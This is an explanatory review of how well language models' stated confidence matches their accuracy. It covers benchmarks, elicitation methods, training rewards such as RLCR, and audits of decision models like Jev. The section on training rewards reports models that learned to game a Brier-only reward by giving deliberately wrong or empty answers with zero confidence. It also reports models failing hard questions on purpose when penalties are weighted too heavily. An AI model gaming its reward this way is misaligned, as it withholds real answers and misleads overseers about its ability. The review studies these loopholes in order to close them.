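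The confidence numbers that language models state are coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% meant moving to the next available threshold and rejecting 39.7%. The researchers therefore weighted the possible digits of the stated number by their token probabilities. This produced 630 different values and reached 98% accuracy with 28.1% of the answers rejected.

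Coarse numbers are a bigger problem when one error would do great harm. In the earlier example with a worst loss of 1,000, answering was sure to be better than the precaution only if confidence was above 99.5%. A model that states whole percentages can express confidence that high only by claiming 100%.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, tests stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from 2025 or early 2026. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, describe its 200 questions, which they keep private so that they don't leak into training data. Each question has four options, and each model answers the whole set three times. The questions cover four areas:

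- spatial reasoning
- calculations that require high precision
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that the model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

The benchmark uses the two-outcome Brier score to score one probability per question, the model's stated chance that its chosen letter is correct. With only a small change to the prompt, evaluators could ask for a probability for each of the four letters instead of just the chosen one, and then compute the many-outcome score as well.

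The Brier scores range from 0.103 to 0.367. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

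ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, which they judge to be Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence at the top of the table is thin. The two models have the same Brier score to three decimal places, and both scores vary by more than that from run to run. The difference in ECE is also within the usual variation. A comparison lower down supports the general point better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost equally accurate, but the second model's ECE is twice as high and its Brier score is much worse. Five of the 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored worse than the honest random guesser, whose expected score is 0.1875.

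One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. This is close to the best models' scores, but one person is a weak baseline.

On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence, although they were right far more often than that. If the most likely of four options has a probability of 25%, the other three must have 25% too. The models evidently had some information that favored one option, but their stated confidence didn't reflect it.

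### Several guesses, each with a probability

Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before they answer. Tian and colleagues applied this to language models by asking for the K best guesses "and the probability that each is correct". They scored only the guess with the highest probability. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of these guesses on three sets of questions, the last of which tests common misconceptions.

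| Model | Questions | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trivia | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT | Science exams | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT | Misconceptions | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | Trivia | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | Science exams | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | Misconceptions | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses instead of one produces large gains on the two harder sets. But much of the improvement may come from lower stated confidence overall, which a general correction could also achieve. After temperature scaling, ChatGPT's Brier score on the science questions was 0.214 with one guess and 0.209 with four, while GPT-4's worsened from 0.165 to 0.185.

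Asking a model for more guesses doesn't always improve its calibration. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked for ten guesses at once on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Compared with P(True), this lowered the expected calibration error of GPT-4.1 from 0.547 to 0.338 but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.409 to 0.535.

When a question has three categories, three guesses give a probability for every option. On an open question, the guesses cover only the answers the model gives, and a dangerous one may be missing. An evaluator who has collected several guesses could still test top-K calibration without calling the model again. Merdjanovska and colleagues also collected a second guess but scored only the first.

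### Agreement among repeated samples

An evaluator can also ask the same question M times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and count the answers:

confidence in a = number of samples that give a ÷ M

For free text, a second model usually judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Counting the sampled answers also gives a share for each alternative, but these shares are imprecise for rare answers. If the tested model answers "dangerous" 1% of the time, ten samples have a 90% chance of missing that answer. About 300 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

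How often a model gives an answer can also differ from the probability it assigns to that answer being true. A model that always reports the most probable category would answer "benign" every time, even if it assigned a 9% probability to danger.

Sampling also wastes computation on duplicate answers. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that when answers were short, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. They use beam search instead, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and ends with a list of distinct answers and their probabilities. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. Five samples all give "Canberra", so the agreement is perfect. Beam search gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and also lists Melbourne, the correct answer.

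This is a practical way to find alternatives, but it requires token probabilities, and it too can miss an improbable answer. Fadeeva and colleagues use the list to calculate a better score for the main answer but don't test the calibration of the other probabilities.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several methods on four text classification tasks. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-32B, with token use given as a multiple of the tokens needed to get only a label.

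| Method | ECE | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.283 | 0.623 | 1.0 |
| One stated number | 0.235 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.202 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.296 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Average stated number over four samples | 0.238 | 0.678 | 6.8 |

Asking for two guesses gave the best ECE and AUROC and used a moderate amount of compute. Agreement across four samples did worst on both measures, perhaps because samples of a simple label rarely differ.

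The ranking can also depend on how the scoring curve is drawn. The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measured the area under the curve. Agreement ranked first of the five methods when straight lines joined the few available thresholds, but last when the curve was drawn in steps, which reflect the choices an operator actually has.

### Separate questions about each candidate

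A model that rates several competing answers in one reply can adjust the numbers so they add up to 1. Asking about each answer in a separate prompt prevents this, so it can reveal incoherence, where the probabilities a model gives to related questions break the laws of probability. Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe a model that knows nothing about a person but gives 60% to both the claim that the person was born in 1980 and the claim that the person was born in 1990. They suspect that seeing a claim in the prompt makes a model more inclined to accept it, especially on subjects it knows little about. In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence across candidate answers was higher on average when the model's own answer was wrong.

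Their method, called DINCO, uses this total to correct the confidence in the first answer. Suppose the question is when someone was born.

1. The model answers "1980".
2. It produces rival answers, called distractors, such as "1990" and "1985". Beam search supplies them if token probabilities are available, and otherwise the model lists them on request.
3. In separate prompts, the model rates the three answers at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.
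4. A small language model checks for overlap. A rival counts for less if it repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the first answer. Here the years all conflict, so each rival has a weight of 1.
5. The ratings add up to 1.6. Since this is more than 1, the first rating is divided by it, which gives 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5.

In symbols, with f for a rating and w for a weight,

adjusted confidence = f(first answer) ÷ max(1, f(first answer) + Σ w × f(rival))

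If the total is below 1, the first rating stays as it is, because the list may omit an answer that the model would rate as likely.

The full method then averages this result with the agreement among samples. If three of five samples said "1980", the final confidence would be (0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

The table compares P(True) with the normalized version and the full method.

| Model and questions | Measure | P(True) | Normalized | Full method |
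|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | ECE | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| | AUROC | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | ECE | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| | AUROC | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | ECE | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| | AUROC | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

Asking about the alternatives therefore improved the confidence reported for the top answer. The ratings of the alternatives also helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC rose and a general lowering of confidence would not explain that.

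The gains depend on access to token probabilities and on the overlap check. Using only the text of GPT-4.1's replies, without token probabilities, the full method had an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of only 0.605. Without the overlap check, normalization raised Qwen3-8B's ECE to 0.358, which is worse than no correction, because differently worded versions of the same answer counted as rivals.

DINCO with five distractors and five samples needs about 32% more computation than ten samples alone, but sampling alone did not match its calibration even with 100 samples.

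DINCO produces most of the numbers an evaluator would need to check the alternatives. Dividing all three ratings in the example by 1.6 gives confidences of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 for the three years. Wang and Stengel-Eskin evaluate only the confidence in the original answer, so their results don't show whether the other numbers are calibrated. A safety classifier's categories are already known, so the evaluator could skip the search for distractors and ask about each category directly.

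### Questions with several correct answers

Some methods count every alternative against the chosen answer, which is a mistake when more than one answer is right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 sampled answers, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. The agreement method gives acetaminophen a confidence of 0.3, although it is correct. If the question had only one correct answer and 18 samples gave it, the confidence would be 0.9.

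The researchers wrote 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers, and tested 15 methods on them. The table shows the percentage accuracy and average confidence of Llama 3.1 70B.

| | One correct answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
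| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| One stated number | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

As the number of correct answers to a question rises, the model is right more often but its measured confidence falls. The drop is steepest for methods that divide confidence among answers. P(True) and the single stated number change much less, because they concern only whether the given answer is correct, but both are far too high throughout. Confidence also falls more in larger models. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the agreement score fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model can give more of the correct answers.

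Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2022 with questions such as "Name any prime number below 208". On problems with several correct answers, GPT-3's stated confidence had a mean squared error of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the token probability of its answer. On multiplication and division problems with one correct answer, the token probability did better, with an error of 0.104 compared with 0.155 for stated confidence.

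When Wang and colleagues mixed the four kinds of question, the AUROC of the agreement method fell to 0.753, from 0.802 on questions with one correct answer. The AUROC of asking the model for several guesses with probabilities fell from 0.607 to 0.484, slightly below chance. They propose adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers instead. This method had an AUROC of 0.767 on the mixture and 0.805 on the single-answer questions, where the best existing methods did about as well. They describe these results as better calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure.

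Adding up the answers' probabilities would be unsafe for the sorting system, because its categories exclude one another. If a model gave "benign" 0.50 and "dangerous" 0.45, the sum of 0.95 would make it look confident when it was almost evenly split. In a classifier for kinds of harm, one request can involve both weapons and fraud, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1, and dividing them by their total would then understate both risks. The evaluator has to establish which answers can be true together before choosing a method.

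### Internal signals and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence can be wrong even when its internal calculations contain better information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied this in three families of open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, the model represents its input as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible lists.

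The researchers trained a probe to predict, from a model's internal state before it began to answer a question, how often it would answer correctly in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The researchers compared the directions the two probes had learned by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the two signals were nearly independent. When the researchers compared ten directions for each quantity instead of one, the result was almost the same as for randomly chosen directions.

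The result also depended on the prompt. By a related measure, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chance of success, but fell as low as −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply.

Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT was better calibrated on trivia questions when it gave the answer and the probability together (ECE 0.068) than when it gave the probability in a second step (ECE 0.131). Miao and Ungar's result might seem to favor asking about confidence in a separate prompt, but an important difference is that they asked for a rating without any solution, while ChatGPT had already answered before the second step. An evaluator would have to test both arrangements on the model in question.

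Miao and Ungar also used the internal signal to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they read the first probe's prediction, then adjusted the model's internal state as it wrote its confidence so that the stated number moved toward the prediction. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

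The correction requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers averaged 50 confidence reports per question, which would take a lot of computation in regular use. They also leave open whether the two signals are similarly separate in larger models. The first probe predicts only how often the model will be right, not which alternative is likely to be true when the model is wrong.

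## Training experiments: rewarding confidence in one answer or in several

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The choice of score matters because a model can learn any behavior that scores well, including giving bad answers.

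### The deliberately wrong answer

Suppose the score is the two-outcome Brier score of the reported answer and nothing else. A model has an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right. If it gives that answer, its best report is a confidence of 0.6, with an expected penalty of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong, with confidence 0, the penalty is 0. The score is proper, but it doesn't reward giving a good answer.

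Models do learn this trick. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its accuracy was zero while its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both a perfect 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) got the same collapse with a smaller model on four datasets, where its accuracy never exceeded 0.03%.

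One way around the problem is to apply the score only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, not to the answer itself. When Damani and colleagues tried this, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence,

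reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as before, so

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is therefore q = p, which gives a calibrated answer an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the example, the sincere answer now has an expected reward of 0.36, while the deliberately wrong one still has 0. If the model gives the sincere answer with a confidence of 1, the expected reward is only 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The paper's main theorem is that this reward encourages both calibration and correctness.

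The one-point bonus is only just large enough to keep hard questions worth attempting. If the Brier penalty counted double, a calibrated answer would be worth p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model would gain by failing hard questions on purpose. Tan and colleagues tested this version on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed some of the source paragraphs. Accuracy was 53.0% on the easiest questions and 9.6% on the hardest, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% when the reward was for correctness alone. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero.

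*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) calls this problem a "safe failure" loophole. It closes the loophole more firmly by giving every correct answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer a reward of at most 0.

### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, so it might seem an equally good choice. With the same one-point bonus, a calibrated answer has an expected reward of

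p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. A sincere answer has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong one only when its chance of being right is above about 0.65. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but can't eliminate the problem, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. For very small p, the expected reward still falls as p rises.

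Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. Under the logarithmic reward, it almost always declined to guess and reported confidence 0. Under the Brier version, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, their 7-billion-parameter model did not fail this way under the logarithmic reward, and its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier version. On similar questions with missing paragraphs, the accuracy of Tan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model on the easiest group fell from 62.7% to 20.2%. The incentive is the same in both experiments, so whether a model exploits it seems to depend on the model and the data.

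Tan and colleagues found that the logarithmic reward is safe if its weight is reduced to 1/ln 202 and confidence is restricted to between 1/203 and 202/203. Accuracy then matched that of training on correctness alone. But the restriction caps confidence at about 99.5%, almost exactly the level the operator in the earlier example needed for answering to be certainly better than the precaution.

### Results with one answer

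In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions were missing both relevant paragraphs, and another third were missing one. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level. The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

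| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it removed about half, leaving an error of 0.21, which is large for anyone who wants to act on the stated confidence. The reward also mattered far more than the written analysis. A model rewarded only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to analyze its uncertainty, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without any analysis.

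A separate experiment in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) supports the result. It used a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward in another form. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

The gains are smaller for some newer models. When Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for correctness alone, and AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. In their study of confidence priors, Wang and colleagues found that RLCR lowered this model's ECE on mathematics without improving discrimination. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidence values that the model produces during training, and that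 it pushes the model toward or away from each value in proportion to how often the model produces it. A model that almost never outputs "30%" therefore gets little training in when to output it. After training, average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, although accuracy was 39.1% lower.

To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on responses whose stated confidences are spread evenly over the range. This improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. The difficulty is probably worse for a probability such as 0.5%, which a model may never state on its own.

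### What the theorem leaves out

RLCR's reward depends only on whether the answer was right and how much confidence the system reported in it. Suppose the sorting system reports "benign, 90%" and divides the remaining 10% into 8% ambiguous and 2% dangerous, when the true shares are 2% ambiguous and 8% dangerous. The system never reports this division, so its reward is the same as if the division were correct. Damani and colleagues note that a complete distribution over the possible answers is sometimes more useful, but they consider it generally impractical when there are very many possible answers.

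The reward also corresponds exactly to one of the families of decisions described earlier, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows. Imagine an operator who accepts an answer if its confidence is at least t and otherwise abstains. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns nothing. Adding up the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

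∫ from 0 to q of (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2

which is half of RLCR's reward. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for users who accept or abstain, with every threshold given equal weight and every wrong answer equally bad. An operator who would lose 1,000 from one kind of error and 1 from another is outside that group.

RLCR does affect the alternatives indirectly. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses per question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. For questions with only one right answer, the total should not exceed 1. After RLCR, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though closer to 1 than those of the model trained on correctness alone.

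### Rewarding several answers

Some of the same researchers then extended the reward to several answers. In March 2026, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give K different answers in a single response, each with its own confidence. The reward is

number of correct answers − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. With K = 1 this is RLCR. The researchers used K = 3 and three datasets:

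- DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and history, and several diagnoses can count as correct.
- The HotpotQA version has one correct answer per question, but one or both relevant paragraphs are missing.
- MBPP contains short programming tasks that different programs can solve.

The table compares this method with ordinary RLCR. To get three answers from the single-answer model, the researchers sampled it three times, so its answers could repeat.

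| Dataset | Training | Average number correct | Accuracy of first answer | ECE of first answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

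The model trained to give three answers found more correct ones and used less than half as many tokens. The confidence reward also improved calibration when the alternatives were included. On DDXPlus, ECE over all three answers was 0.04, compared with 0.10 for a model trained to give three answers without the reward. On MBPP, it was 0.33 compared with 0.51, which is still poor.

Two results were clearly worse. The first diagnosis on DDXPlus was right 12 percentage points less often. On HotpotQA, the first answer's ECE more than doubled, because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. Confidences that add up to 1 would do no harm in the sorting system, whose three categories cover every case.

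With a complete list, the reward even solves the original problem. If the system must give a probability to all three categories and exactly one is true, the number of correct answers is always 1, and the reward becomes

1 − (1/3) × many-outcome Brier score

The system has to list every answer, so it can't gain by choosing a wrong one, and it does best by reporting the true probability of each category. But with thousands of possible diagnoses, the reward favors the K most probable ones. A rare but deadly disease ranked fourth would be missing from a list of three, even if the list was well calibrated. ECE over all the answers also pools the diseases, so the low ECE on DDXPlus doesn't show that the probabilities for any particular disease are right.

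Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, had models spread their probability over all the answers they could list, with "None of the above" for the rest. They used RLCR's reward, but gave −1 to any response whose probabilities didn't add up to 1. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.318 after training with one stated confidence, 0.261 with two guesses and 0.180 with the whole distribution, at nearly equal accuracy. On olympiad mathematics, asking an untrained model for a distribution lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, but training restored it. The experiment supports listing alternatives as a way to improve the calibration of the top answer. It provides little evidence about the alternatives' probabilities, because the researchers measured only the top answer's calibration and rewarded the list for adding up to 1, which it can do even if the probabilities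 are badly divided among the alternatives.

Training is simpler for a decision model, which returns a probability for each listed option instead of text. Suppose the model samples one option, a, according to its stated probabilities. Its reward is 1 − R_a if a is correct and −R_a if not, where R_a is the probability it stated for a. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) and *SanSi* (2026) show that, averaged over the samples, training on this reward moves the probabilities in exactly the direction that lowers the many-outcome Brier score. If R_a were not subtracted, the model would do best by putting all its probability on one option.

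*SanSi* reports ECEs of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 in three training runs with this reward, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, at similar accuracy. When the correct label is known, *Narrow Decision Models* recommends minimizing a scoring rule directly, which has the same optimum and avoids the noise of random draws. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the developer sees only the result of the chosen action. For example, an office that sends a message to the wrong department learns that its choice was wrong but not which department was right.

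### Confidence that follows consistency

A good reward doesn't guarantee that the model learns to recognize its errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, September 2026) trained 10 open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Accuracy meant the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The researchers put each topic entirely in either the training set or the test set, so a model might train on other branches of medicine and then be tested on ophthalmology.

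Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. Afterwards the correlation was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from the trained models giving their predictions through a linear probe instead of in words.

The researchers then compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on a few options. It is 1 if one option gets all the probability and 0 if every option gets an equal share. When a model reliably gets a question wrong, its consistency is high but its accuracy is near zero, so one can use such questions to tell whether a prediction follows consistency or accuracy.

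On medical questions, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across all 10 models and 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy.

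Yax and colleagues suggest that a model has access only to its own beliefs and may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. On familiar topics, it can also learn from experience how often it is right. The models they tested were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may do better. If the pattern holds, though, it is a serious problem for safety classifiers. A classifier that consistently labels a new kind of dangerous request "benign" would report high confidence, because nothing in its own output would distinguish the request from a harmless one. Collecting the probabilities of the alternatives wouldn't help much, since "dangerous" would get a low probability.

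### Scores for rare, dangerous answers

Even a reward that covers the dangerous answer may barely penalize an error in that answer's probability. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, and a system asked "Is this request dangerous?" gives "yes" a probability of 0.001 for every request. The operator in the earlier example would calculate an expected loss of about 1 from answering, compared with 5 for the precaution, and would answer. The actual loss would average about 10.

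Under the two-outcome Brier score, the expected cost of the misstatement is

(0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081

while under the logarithmic score it is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

The expected Brier penalty for a wrong probability depends only on its distance from the true one, so saying 0.001 when the truth is 0.01, a tenfold error, adds the same penalty as saying 0.509 when the truth is 0.5. The logarithmic score penalizes the tenfold error about 87 times as much as the other. A model trained on the Brier score can therefore gain more from small improvements on uncertain questions than from getting the probabilities of rare dangers right.

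The logarithmic score also varies more by chance, so its advantage over the Brier score is smaller than the difference between the scores suggests. To show that 0.01 is a better forecast than 0.001, with a gap of two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 2,000 such requests with the Brier score and about 1,100 with the logarithmic score.

Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid reward, which is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It behaves like the Brier score at low confidence and like the logarithmic score near certainty. The last column of the table gives the expected reward for a sincere, calibrated answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

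| Reward | Cost of saying "dangerous, 0.1%" when the truth is 1% | Cost of saying "safe, 99.9%" when the truth is 99% | Sincere answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR (Brier) | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.36 |
| Logarithmic, with bonus | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.07 |
| Hybrid | 0.00004 | 0.014 | 0.23 |

The hybrid penalizes the dangerous error heavily and still favors sincere answers, but only if the system reports its confidence that the request is safe. If it reports its probability that the request is dangerous instead, the penalty is even smaller than RLCR's. The hybrid can also lower accuracy. On one of the four datasets, a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy on the easiest group was 33%, compared with 53% for training that rewarded only correctness. Accuracy was similar for the two methods on the other three datasets.

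A developer who knows the operator's losses could design the reward around them. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward that adds up accept-or-abstain scores across thresholds keeps both of RLCR's incentives as long as every threshold has a positive weight. The developer could put most of the weight near 99.5%, where the operator's decision changes, but the model would then have little incentive to report its confidence accurately at other levels.

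## Audits of models that give every option a probability

A decision model returns a probability for every listed option, so an evaluator can test whether the alternatives' probabilities are sound when the top option is well calibrated, without having to extract them or ask for them separately. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) dates the release of Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, to September 15, 2026, and identifies 28 research papers on such models from the following nine days. By October, Liquid AI offered d1 and OpenAI offered GPT-6 Luna Decisions. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft had a competing model too.

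### What a decision model returns

The user sends a text and one or more questions with fixed answers. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes the three kinds of question that Jev accepts:

- A list question (TypeSafe's name is "Choice") returns a probability for each option, and these add up to 1.
- A yes/no question ("Noul", short for Bernoulli) returns the probability of "yes".
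- A scale question ("Score") places the text on a series of described levels.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a real request about a customer whose payments kept failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the message, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. The sorting system could list "benign", "ambiguous" and "dangerous" in one question, or ask separately whether the request is dangerous.

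TypeSafe has not published how Jev computes its probabilities. Many open decision models use a version of the token method described earlier. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, give the usual formula. If the model's raw score for option a is z_a, then

R_a = exp(z_a ÷ T) ÷ Σ over options b of exp(z_b ÷ T)

Fitting T on labeled cases is the temperature scaling described earlier. It keeps the options in the same order, so it can correct the confidence in "benign" while leaving "ambiguous" above "dangerous" in cases where "dangerous" should rank higher.

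### Calibration of the top option

The largest test so far, by Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), is favorable. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* reports results on 37 public datasets, from film reviews and exam questions to content moderation. The 346,009 requests to Jev cost less than $10 in total. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to two open-weight language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the token probabilities of the options. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of Jev's question types, with yes/no questions split by whether a request asked about one label or many.

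| Question | Probability tested | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of options (22 datasets) | Top option | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes/no questions (8 datasets) | "Yes" | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| One yes/no question for each of many labels | "Yes" | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

On list questions, Jev's confidence in its top option was close to its accuracy overall. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05 or less on 14 of the 22 datasets, but reached 0.279 on a dataset about identifying the emotion in a short message. Confidence also helped identify errors. On a set of banking requests with 77 categories, accuracy was 79.7% overall and 96.3% for the more confident half of the answers.

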